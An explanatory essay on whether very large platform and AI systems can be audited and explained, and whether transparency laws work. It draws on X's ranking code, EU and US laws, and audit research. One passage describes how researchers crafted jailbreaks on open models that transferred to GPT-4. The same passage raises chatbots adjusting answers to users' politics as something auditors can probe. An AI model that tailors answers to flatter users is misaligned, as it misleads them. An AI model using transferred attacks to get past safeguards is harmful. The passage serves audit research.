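# Can humans audit and explain very large AI and platform systems, and do transparency requirements work?

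## What it means to audit, explain or disclose a very large system

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that people outside a company or public body should be able to find out how its automated systems work and what they do. Over the past decade, legislators in Europe and the United States have turned this principle into law. Operators of very large online platforms, and companies that build or use AI systems, now have to publish information about their systems, explain particular decisions, or let outsiders examine the systems. Supporters expect these duties to give the public some control over the systems. Critics doubt that anyone can usefully examine software of this size, and suspect that the duties mostly produce paperwork.

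### Does a feed favour one party?

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the feed on X, formerly Twitter, favours one political party. Software called a ranking system chooses and orders the posts each user sees. X has published large parts of this software, so the obvious way to find out is to read it.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the version of its code that X released in September 2025. It has roughly 615,000 lines across dozens of services, and they judged that even reading all of it would miss most of what decides a user's feed. So they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the component responsible, until they reached 13 points where the trace led outside the published code.

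When the relevant switch in the code is on, X's language model, Grok, gives each post 13 labels, including one for political inclination, with values such as left, right and neutral. A programmer wrote in a comment next to it that the label is used only for metrics. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input that uses the label in the release. This doesn't establish that the feed is politically neutral, because a feed can lean toward a party even if none of its components identifies parties.

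The reason lies in how the system scores posts. For each of some 1,700 candidates, a machine-learning model predicts the probability that this particular user will like the post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

X's 2025 release omits the model and sets all 30 weights to zero, because X sets the real values elsewhere. An earlier file from X gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 20% chance of liking post B and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. Measured in likes, A scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37 and B scores 0.20 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.254, so A ranks first. If a reply counts only ten times as much as a like, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.22, so B ranks first.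 If one party's posts start more arguments than the other's, the higher reply weight helps that party, though whoever chose it may never have thought about politics. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X does change these weights, and that those it published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

Even a reader with the code and every weight would need to know how millions of people behave. Researchers can instead measure the system's results, such as amplification, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* defines as the extra reach that content gets compared with some neutral baseline. Twitter had such a baseline because, when it introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of accounts, nearly two million of them active daily, on a reverse-chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification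 of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with accounts on the ranked feed and found that in six of seven countries the ranked feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

This study is about as good as evidence on the question gets, but it has two limits. It describes Twitter in 2020, before the company changed owners and rebuilt its ranking system at least twice. It also doesn't establish the cause of the pattern it found. When Twitter published the study, it wrote that it had identified what was happening but that establishing why was "significantly more difficult", because the pattern came from the interaction between people and the platform. Twitter found this difficult even with access to its own code, data and engineers.

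### Ranking systems, language models and scoring models

Platform ranking systems are hard to inspect because there is no single object to look at. The X feed draws on about 35 sources just for posts by accounts the user does not follow, then passes them through filters, a ranking model that makes 15 predictions, a chain of multipliers, and a final stage that mixes in advertisements and other modules. Engineers run experiments all the time, so two users may be on different settings at once. In March 2023 X's owner, Elon Musk, said updates came every 24 to 48 hours, but the public copy that Bekavac and Mayer studied has had two substantive updates since its first release. Each user also gets a different feed. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), which used test accounts during that year's US presidential election, reports that left-leaning accounts saw left-leaning figures amplified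 and right-leaning ones reduced, with the opposite pattern for right-leaning accounts. A single figure for the whole feed would average these opposite effects together.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, poses a different problem. The program that runs it is fairly short. Nearly everything an auditor would want to understand is in its weights, billions of numbers that a training process adjusts until the model predicts text well. A person can set the 30 ranking weights described above by hand, but no engineer writes a language model's weights, and looking at one of them doesn't show what it does. The range of possible inputs is also practically unlimited, so any test covers only a small fraction of them.

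Ranking systems have started to incorporate language models. X's 2025 code acts on Grok's classification of posts as spam, gore or adult content, but doesn't define those terms because the classification happens inside the model. X then rewrote the system and published the new code on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). In the notes to a later version of that code, X (2026) said it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb, and now relied on a model based on Grok. This leaves fewer rules to read, and reading them was already a poor guide to what the feed shows. The release includes a working model, but it is a miniature version with two layers.

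Scoring models for credit or hiring are usually much smaller. They take in facts about an applicant, such as income or years of experience, and produce a number that a bank or employer compares with a cut-off. In simple cases the formula would fit on a page. These models are hard to examine mostly because few people can see them. The vendor may treat the formula as a trade secret, and the employer who bought the tool may know little about it. An applicant sees only one decision and can't tell from it how the model treats other people. Nobody can see some of the errors, because a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. In the Netherlands, tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefit. It flagged people with a migration background disproportionately often, and when wrongly accused families challenged the results, they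 were told that officials could not see the algorithm's inputs.

### Disclosure, explanation and audit

A disclosure duty is a legal requirement to publish or hand over information about a system. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output or behaves in a particular way. An audit is an examination of a system or company against stated criteria by someone who did not build or run it.

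A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. X disclosed hundreds of thousands of lines of code but explained little. A bank that refuses a loan and cites a short credit history has explained its decision while disclosing almost nothing about its model. That explanation may sound plausible but be wrong, if the short history played no part in the calculation. A faithful explanation states what actually produced the output, and the applicant normally can't tell whether the bank's explanation is faithful.

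The result of an audit depends a lot on who picks the criteria. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a survey by a British research body, notes that an independent auditor may bring their own definition of problematic behaviour, while an auditor working for a client may adopt one that reflects the client's interests. The survey also separates audit from accountability. Accountability requires somebody who can question the company, judge its answers and impose consequences, and an audit report alone does not provide this.

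The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, shows how many different audiences there are:

- The public gets a plain-language description of the main factors in a platform's ranking.
- An affected person, for instance someone whose post the platform has removed, gets reasons for that decision.
- Researchers whom the authorities have approved can obtain unpublished data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections. The law neither names source code as part of this nor rules it out.
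- Regulators can order a very large platform to explain the design and logic of its ranking system.
- An auditor, whom the platform selects and pays, examines its compliance from the inside.

A disclosure that helps one audience may be useless to another. An ordinary user can do nothing with a log of ten million ranking decisions, and a plain-language paragraph gives a researcher very little to work with.

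### What each level of access can establish

Black-box access means being able only to put inputs into a system and see its outputs. On platforms, researchers typically use sock-puppet accounts, which are test accounts, run by a researcher or a script, that imitate users to record what the platform shows them. A researcher can give two of these accounts different interests and compare their feeds to show that the platform treats the two profiles differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute cautions in its survey that sock puppets are at best a proxy for real people. Scraping, the automatic collection of public pages, can support claims about how common something is, but not about what caused it.

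Inside access means access to a system's code, model weights, training data, logs or internal documents. It can show what the engineers were trying to achieve, which the Ada Lovelace Institute considers the main use of a code audit. According to its survey, an inspector is very unlikely to find a single line of code that causes harm, because harmful behaviour tends to emerge only when the system runs on real data. Small systems can be an exception. Computer scientists who reviewed the code of a DNA forensics program found an undisclosed function that dropped data and could make the program wrongly include more people as matches.

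"Inside" also comes in degrees. Bekavac and Mayer sorted the components of X's system into four tiers:

1. A reader can fully reconstruct some components, such as the rule that drops any post older than 48 hours.
2. For others the logic is visible and the real setting is missing. The code multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and multiplies by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the original score. X can override both numbers.
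3. Some code only calls an outside service, such as the ranking model, and receives an answer.
4. A few components appear as bare names. One is a table of "evergreen" posts, which may qualify for extra routes into people's feeds on criteria that the release does not contain.

The components that determine which posts X removes and how it ranks the rest fall mainly into the last two tiers. The repository also still contains code from 2023 that the 2025 system never calls, so an auditor who did not check which code runs would report mechanisms that X has retired.

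Bekavac and Mayer argue that black-box tests can show only *that* a system behaves in some way, and that code can help to show where the behaviour arises. This seems right, but Twitter's study suggests that reading the code may not be enough. People with full inside access could not say why the political right got more amplification. Their best evidence came from an experiment on live users, which requires control over the platform, not just permission to read its files.

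### Why the systems are opaque

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three sources of opacity, which call for different remedies. The first is deliberate secrecy, where companies and governments withhold information to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming the system. A law can order them to hand it over, though the worry about gaming is sometimes justified, since spammers could use published moderation rules to avoid detection. The second is lack of technical skill. Most citizens and many officials cannot read code, so the remedy is to train or hire people who can. The third is the nature of learned models, which reach their outputs through calculations over enormous numbers of values that do not correspond to steps in human reasoning. A disclosure order cannot remove this kind of opacity, because the company's own engineers face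 it too.

Grok's spam label is opaque in all of these ways. X does not disclose the prompt or the model, few people would have the expertise to analyze them, and even those people could not tell from the weights how the model defines spam. Bekavac and Mayer add that an auditor who ran the model again on the same post might get a different label. X does store the label it used, so access to the stored labels would at least let an auditor check which label the system acted on.

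The reasons for opacity differ from system to system. A simple credit model is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, so a disclosure duty could in principle remove most of the opacity. Fully disclosing a large language model would not remove the source of opacity that is hardest to address.

### The main laws

Some DSA duties apply to every intermediary service, others only to online platforms, and further ones only to the very large services (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *The EU Digital Services Act*). The other laws apply based on the kind of decision or the kind of model.

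| Law | Main duty |
|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms describe how they rank content; those with over 45 million monthly EU users also assess risks, undergo yearly audits and give approved researchers data |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that make significant decisions about people by wholly automated means give them meaningful information about the logic involved |
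| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models document them; people can request an explanation of certain high-risk decisions |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced AI models publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state |
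| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced AI models take on safety and transparency duties |

### The questions in dispute

Whether duties like these can bring very large systems under control depends on six questions:

1. Can outsiders get the data they need, when the company that holds it may prefer that they do not?
2. Can tests from outside measure what a system does reliably enough for a regulator to act on the result?
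3. Are the explanations true, especially for models that nobody can read directly?
4. Do explanations help the people who receive them to understand, contest or change a decision?
5. Do companies behave differently because they have to disclose?
6. Will auditors report honestly on the companies that choose and pay them?

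## The case that disclosure, explanation and audit duties can work

Supporters of these duties base their case on five modest premises, and evidence could disprove any of them. They rarely make the stronger claim that anyone could read a very large system from end to end.

### 1. An overseer can test a claim without understanding the whole system

An auditor who doesn't understand the whole system needs a claim precise enough to check. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, a study of what AI auditing could learn from other fields, point out that no auditor can examine a whole platform alone. They suggest that an auditor might ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the US Fair Housing Act, instead of asking "Is there bias?" Answering the narrower question doesn't require knowing how the rest of the platform works.

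Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, designed a test of this kind for the models that score how relevant a post or advertisement is to each user:

1. The auditor submits a piece of content, such as a job advertisement, with a list of users whose gender the auditor already knows.
2. The platform calculates a relevance score for each user.
3. The platform adds random noise to the scores, using a technique called differential privacy, so that they reveal very little about any one person.
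4. The auditor compares the distribution of scores for men with the distribution for women.

The noise means the auditor needs more users to reach the same statistical confidence. For the fairness measure that Imana and colleagues analysed, the increase is about fourfold in typical settings and never more than 6.34-fold, so a test that needed 1,000 users without noise would typically need about 4,000 with it. The auditor sees no code, weights or training data. The test also removes a common problem for outsiders, who often can't tell whether women saw an advertisement less because the platform scored them lower or because other advertisers bid more. The test is still a design, and running it would require a platform's cooperation.

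Explanations can also give an auditor something to test. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) discusses a nightclub bouncer who discriminates and lies about his reasons. A single guest can't catch the lie. But if the bouncer says he turned one guest away over her shoes and then admits another in the same shoes, the two cases together are evidence against him. An auditor who collected many explanations from a lender could look for similar contradictions.

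This premise would be hard to defend if systems regularly passed well-designed tests and then caused the harm those tests were designed to detect, or if competent auditors testing the same claim repeatedly reached different conclusions.

### 2. Companies choose secrecy, and a law can overrule the choice

Söderlund's *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) examines the law behind the deliberate secrecy that Burrell described. Companies often rely on trade secrecy because it is easier to get than a patent. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive can protect information indefinitely if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

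The same directive allows EU or national law to require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities for reasons of public interest. Söderlund argues that the EU AI Act uses this permission. The Act lists what authorities may see, regardless of any legal protection the company invokes, and requires officials to keep it confidential. The company therefore can't cite trade secrecy to refuse an inspection, though its secrets remain protected from competitors.

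She accepts that some secrecy is legitimate, since competitors could copy a published system. She also accepts that these powers don't make complex models easier to understand. Supporters would have to give up this premise if authorities with strong powers still received incomplete or unusable files, or if companies could delay inspection by contesting each order until they had replaced the system.

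### 3. Different people can see different amounts

Many objections to transparency are about making information public. The American legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency", in which a trusted expert body sees everything under a duty of confidentiality and the public sees less. Söderlund quotes his view that agencies should be able to "look under the hood" of advanced technologies, and reads the AI Act as a version of his idea with several levels of access.

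| Who looks | What the AI Act lets them see |
|---|---|
| National market surveillance authorities | Documentation and the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems; source code if other checks prove insufficient |
| Notified bodies, which are accredited organisations that certify products | Largely the same material, without the source code |
| Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection regulators | Documentation; they can also request further tests |
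| The EU's AI Office | Documentation of general-purpose models and any other information it needs to assess compliance |
| People affected by certain high-risk decisions | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The Commission's original proposal would have let notified bodies see source code. Söderlund suspects that legislators dropped this provision because AI companies feared leaks. Notified bodies may also examine few systems, because many providers of high-risk tools, for example in hiring or education, will be able to assess their own compliance.

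To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the model's weights, or work in a secure room at the company. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose roughly 300 inspectors examine nuclear facilities on site.

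A harder problem is that the public can't see whether the trusted body did its job. Pasquale's own example is the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of whether Google manipulated search results to favour its own services. The agency closed the case with a short statement despite an internal recommendation to sue, which Pasquale suggested political appointees had overruled. Similar allegations in Europe led to a fine of €2.42 billion in 2017. A pattern of cases like the American one, or serious leaks from confidential inspections, would be strong evidence against qualified transparency.

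### 4. Other industries already oversee complex systems through records, standards and inspection

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems, most of them American. In finance, private auditors check company accounts against common standards, and a public board oversees the auditors. In aviation, disclosures through a whistleblower programme can prompt the regulator to examine a company's documents. In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects clinical trials and patient records. After a product goes on sale, the FDA also collects reports of harm and flags products with repeated complaints for further review, so inspectors working from these reports don't need to predict everything that could go wrong.

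All 13 systems give the auditor some access to confidential information, and nearly all have specific standards that limit what the auditor has to check. When a company selects and pays its own third-party auditor, the auditor must be accredited. Raji and colleagues classify only four of the systems as requiring publication of the audit's contents, so most of this oversight depends on what auditors can see. AI auditors usually lack comparable access, which they call the most significant weakness of current AI auditing.

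The comparison shows that this kind of oversight is possible for complicated organisations, but not that it works well. Enron, for example, had an auditor. Unlike an approved drug, a platform's ranking system may also change every week. Casper and colleagues say that a "black cloud" of constantly changing components is even harder to evaluate than a black box. Supporters reply that audits can be repeated, and Raji and colleagues recommend doing so after release. The comparison would fail if inspection in the older industries depends on things that AI lacks, such as a stable product and an agreed way to measure harm.

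### 5. Disclosure changes conduct when people act on it

A company can hand over accurate information and carry on exactly as before. The best-known account of when disclosure does more than this comes from Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, a study of 18 policies that included nutrition labels, school report cards and corporate financial reporting. They describe an "action cycle", and the restaurant inspections in Los Angeles County with which they open *What Makes Transparency Work?*, the book's fourth chapter, are a convenient example:

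1. The county has restaurants display their inspection results as a letter grade.
2. Customers notice the grade and understand it.
3. Some customers make the grade part of how they choose where to eat, and avoid restaurants with a C.
4. The owner notices the lost business and connects it with the grade.
5. The owner cleans up the kitchen, the next inspection produces a better grade, and the cycle starts again.

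The crucial steps are the third and the fifth. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct at Harvard, new information has to become part of how both the people who use it and the organisations that disclose it routinely make decisions. The project lists several obstacles: people have limited attention and understanding, firms try to game the system, and users may have no real alternative to choose. Technology can help at each step, for instance by letting users contribute information, but it doesn't free these policies from politics and economics, according to *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a later chapter of the book.

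Fung and colleagues found that transparency policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it. They argue that a successful policy must produce accurate information, keep ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes and, above all, focus on what ordinary citizens need.

The cycle fits some AI systems better than others. Someone who dislikes how a platform ranks posts can leave or, where there is one, switch to a chronological feed, and the platform will notice if enough people do. A rejected job applicant can't choose a different hiring algorithm, so someone else, such as a regulator, an investor or a journalist, has to apply the pressure. Casper and colleagues describe how documentation duties could also work before anyone reads the documents, because developers who must record their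 decisions may take fewer risks if they know they could have to defend them later.

Evidence would count against this premise if it showed that recipients ignore the information or cannot use it, that they understand it but choose as before, or that companies improve the reported figure without changing the practice behind it.

### The conditions supporters attach

Almost all supporters of these duties think the quality of an audit or disclosure matters. Casper and colleagues warn that a poor audit can make things worse by giving the public false confidence in a system.

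**Inside access.** Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't, without further assumptions, show that there are none. Outside testers also have to guess which inputs matter, while an auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the model toward a forbidden output. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on leading models of 2023, including GPT-4, by doing this to openly available models and trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. An auditor with the weights can also train the model a little further (fine-tuning) to see whether harmful knowledge the developer suppressed comes back.

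An auditor may want to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to suit a user's politics. If it doesn't, test conversations can only provide more examples of it not doing so. With inside access, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is better evidence that the model doesn't respond to the difference, although the classifier may be too weak to detect it.

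Documents and data can also help auditors explain what their tests find. In a hypothetical example from Farley and Lansang, customers complain about an insurer's prices, and an auditor's test applications confirm that some neighbourhoods pay more. The auditor needs the company's records to find the cause and propose a remedy. The records show that the model relies on old accident data from a time when many young drivers lived in those neighbourhoods.

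*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, show how the actual system behaves, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Enough queries could settle whether an insurer charges one neighbourhood more on average, but not whether a chatbot will never help anyone build a weapon.

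Raji and colleagues complain that legal terms such as "automated decision system" are too broad for an auditor to know what performance to expect. But Casper and colleagues note that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. This suggests publishing fixed audit criteria but not the exact test cases.

**Independent auditors.** Raji and colleagues think an audit may be no different from a company auditing itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and little happens afterwards. They describe an audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. The auditor reviewed the documentation for one assessment without independently evaluating the data or models, and readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the results. They would rather have a regulator or accreditation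 body choose auditors, or a central fund pay them, with an oversight board to discipline those who break the rules.

Söderlund considers sanctions essential to effective oversight. Under the AI Act, authorities can order a non-compliant system off the market and fine companies up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. Raji and colleagues also propose registering all audit reports in a database, at least in summary, so that companies cannot hide unfavorable ones.

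**Protection for researchers and whistleblowers.** Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that scrutinised it. Raji and colleagues want professional standards to limit auditors' legal liability, and auditors would lose their accreditation if, for example, they sold a company's information to its competitors. They would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. Söderlund notes that EU trade secrets law already recognises whistleblowing as a lawful form of disclosure.

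These conditions are reasonable, but they make the case harder to refute, because a supporter can blame almost any failure on a missing condition. The fairest tests therefore examine places where most of the conditions hold, or compare what happens when a regulator adds one. Legislatures may also never impose all of them together. Casper and colleagues expect developers to resist deeper access unless the law requires it. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2003) observe in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that the people who benefit from disclosure are scattered and rarely organised enough to defend it, while the companies that must disclose may see it as a threat to their reputation, markets or political influence.

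## The case that they cannot, and what its supporters would do instead

Critics of disclosure and audit laws make several objections, and a reader can accept one without accepting the rest. Some doubt that inspecting a system this large can give anyone control over it. Others accept that it might work for experts, but expect auditors to check paperwork and ordinary people to ignore what companies tell them. The critics also propose different remedies, most of which need some of the same access that these laws try to provide.

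### Seeing a system and controlling it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) is a much-cited critique of transparency as an ideal. Its target is a chain of reasoning in which observing a system produces knowledge and knowledge makes it possible to govern the system. Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of this ideal, and these matter most for platforms and AI:

- Exposure may change nothing if a company can afford to ignore it. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far proved stronger than the calls for openness.
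- Disclosure can hurt people, for instance by exposing a vulnerable group to hostile authorities.
- An organisation can bury the important facts, as when it answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of printed paper.
- Individuals have to find the information, interpret it and work out whether it matters.
- People learn how a complex system behaves by changing parts of it and watching what happens, and permission to look doesn't let them do that.
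- Some systems puzzle their own makers. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access couldn't say exactly where the problem arose.
- Code and training data show a system at one moment, and the system keeps changing.

Supporters of this view would rather study how the people and software in a system interact than inspect the software alone, because software, users, staff and advertisers jointly produce a feed. They offer questions for whoever designs the oversight, including whether anyone should build the system at all, instead of an inspection procedure.

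This is a good argument against disclosure on its own, which few supporters of transparency defend. Söderlund, for example, treats sanctions as essential. A law can also fix some of the limits by requiring searchable files instead of paper and giving auditors the right to run experiments. The sixth limit, the opacity of learned models that Burrell described, is the most serious one for large AI models because a law can't fix it.

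### Audits go out of date

An audit of a platform may no longer describe it a month later. *Towards platform observability* (Rieder and Hofmann, 2020) gives the example of YouTube, which uses one model to pick hundreds of candidate videos and another to rank them. Both models draw on user activity, so the recommendations can change when users change their habits, even if no engineer has touched the code. In online advertising, placing a single ad may involve a cascade of auctions, each with its own algorithms and data.

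Musk claimed in 2023 that X updates its system every 24 to 48 hours. If that is right, X makes about 180 to 365 updates between one yearly audit and the next. Most of them are probably trivial, but the auditor can't know in advance which ones are.

Automated tests can keep a narrow finding up to date, such as whether job advertisements reach men and women equally. For a broader verdict, the auditor could examine how the company tests and approves changes, since that procedure should change less often than the code.

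### Audits that mainly reassure

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, watched audit spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he argues that auditors of large organisations often examine the organisation's own system for controlling the work rather than the work itself, because that system leaves records they can check. Organisations respond by producing more records. Some set up a compliance unit that deals with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Others start to value what the auditors can measure more than the purpose of the work.

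Suppose an auditor has to decide whether a platform manages the risks its feed poses to elections. The auditor can confirm that the platform has a risk committee, that the committee met four times and that a senior manager signed its report, but all of this could be true even if the feed badly distorted an election.

Power thinks that what such audits produce is comfort. Outsiders can rarely tell a thorough audit from an empty one, and when a scandal shows that an audit failed, people tend to blame that auditor and demand more auditing. This makes the practice hard to discredit. (Adding an overseer for the auditors raises the question of who checks the overseer.)

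His book interprets a trend and doesn't measure how many audits are empty, so it can't establish that platform audits will be empty. It does give readers good reason to ask of any audit report whether the auditor tested the feed or only the paperwork about it. Procedures can matter too, since a company with no process for catching harmful changes will catch fewer of them.

### Disclosures that nobody reads

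In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) attack a different kind of duty, in which a law requires a company to give standard information to someone making a choice. They found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, then surveyed the research on whether such disclosure works.

Supporters cite a study which found that about 1 in 1,000 people scrolled through a website's terms when the site offered them before the agreement. The median visit lasted 29 seconds, enough to read fewer than 150 words of pages that averaged over 2,000. A software website once hid an offer of $1,000 in its licence for anyone who responded, and the first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads. In another case, researchers who wanted patients to understand how health plans paid their doctors posted them the information,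 then telephoned to quiz them and repeat it. Most patients still couldn't answer more than half of the questions.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think failure is built into mandatory disclosure, because lawmakers, companies and readers all have to do their part well. For example, if each step in the five-step cycle that Fung and colleagues describe succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole cycle would succeed only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

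In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay for The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simplifying forms solves only the overload within a single document, not the accumulation of documents. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a much better mortgage form, which did well in laboratory tests, but a borrower at a real closing receives at least 50 forms. Each lawmaker takes up a little of the public's attention, and none is responsible for the total.

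The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, a response to the book that grew out of this work, argues that the two professors overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. The professors concede at least one such case, the letter grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows, which seem to have influenced customers and improved hygiene because anyone can understand them. But they doubt that lawmakers can reduce most complicated choices to one grade, or resist adding to it later.

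Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence mostly concerns consumers, so it has little bearing on disclosure to regulators or researchers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends aiming disclosures about AI training data at intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that reliable intermediaries are a substitute for mandated disclosure and don't need it. This is plausible for restaurants and hotels, where a reviewer can pay for a meal or a room, but much less so for platforms, because a reviewer can't see other people's feeds.

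Experts still need information that is both relevant and true. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. A photographer can learn from the summary whether the data include copyrighted work, but not whether they include her photographs. Shen and colleagues say she would need to be able to query the dataset, which no current policy requires developers to allow.

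They also caution the many advocates who treat food labels as a model for AI. When the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped verifying labels this way. A summary of training data would be even harder for outsiders to check, because a model can learn from a text without reproducing it.

### Explanations that leave the system alone

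Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale criticised the individual version of transparency in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), written shortly before the GDPR took effect. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation could fail just as consent has, since people already click through requests to use their data without gaining any real control. To benefit from an explanation, a person has to notice that a decision was automated, ask about it, understand the answer and then challenge it, usually with little time, money or expertise.

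Even someone who successfully challenges a decision may change only her own result. Suppose a lender's model underrates everyone who has recently moved house. An applicant who complains may get her loan after a human review, while the model continues to underrate the others.

Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that apply before anyone suffers harm, such as impact assessments and certification, and in letting organisations act for groups of people. The GDPR already lets people authorise a nonprofit to complain on their behalf, and a nonprofit that collected many explanations could look for the contradictions that Farley and Lansang describe. But companies write their own impact assessments, and certification is a form of audit, so Power's objection applies to both.

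### Judging systems by results

Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that people often don't need to know how a system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. They trusted these drugs because patients got better. London thinks regulators should likewise demand careful evidence that an AI system is accurate and reliable for a particular use, without requiring doctors to be able to explain it.

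Medicine also shows how a convincing explanation can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

The best reply also comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that researchers trained in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One readable model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. A test on past records would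 have shown the rule to be accurate. A prospective trial could have exposed the error, but patients might have died during it, whereas a doctor could see the error by reading the rule.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system passes all n randomly chosen tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n, or about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 tests. A chatbot that answered 100 million questions a day could meet that standard and still fail up to 100,000 times a day.

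The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, and the company holds the records of that use. The company also controls the random assignment that a proper trial of a feed would need. Auditors who judge a system by its results may not have to read its code or weights, but they would still need access to those records and a way to run trials.

### Using models that people can read

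Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that when a decision can seriously affect someone's life, developers should use a model simple enough to read. She points out that an explanation added to a black box afterwards can't match the model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model.

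Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin and her colleagues produced a rule of about the same accuracy on data from Florida:

1. Predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
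3. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin argues that a model this simple can be as accurate as a complex one, at least when the data arrive as meaningful facts such as age or number of convictions. Most people assume otherwise, but many different models often predict about equally well from such data, and some of them are likely to be simple. She suggests that no one should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version of her proposal would require the developer to report how well the interpretable alternatives performed.

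This seems right for many credit, hiring and court models, and it would make disclosure much more useful. But a readable rule isn't necessarily fair. Anyone can see that this one treats young men differently, and people will still disagree about whether it should. It also predicts arrests, which depend partly on where the police look. Outsiders would still need inside access to confirm that a court or lender runs the published model.

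Rudin's claim is weaker for images and language, where the raw inputs are pixels or fragments of words with little meaning of their own. She describes image models that justify a classification by pointing to similar parts of known examples, such as the head of a bird, but these are still neural networks. Nobody has built a language model that performs as well as the leading chatbots and whose workings a person can follow. Her advice therefore amounts to keeping these chatbots out of high-stakes decisions, and anyone who wants to use them there has to rely on something closer to London's approach.

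### Watching platforms continuously

Rieder and Hofmann propose "observability", which would replace occasional looks inside the black box with permanent observation. Observers would look beyond the algorithm to a platform's effects on society, follow those effects over time, and build lasting institutions with the skills to interpret them.

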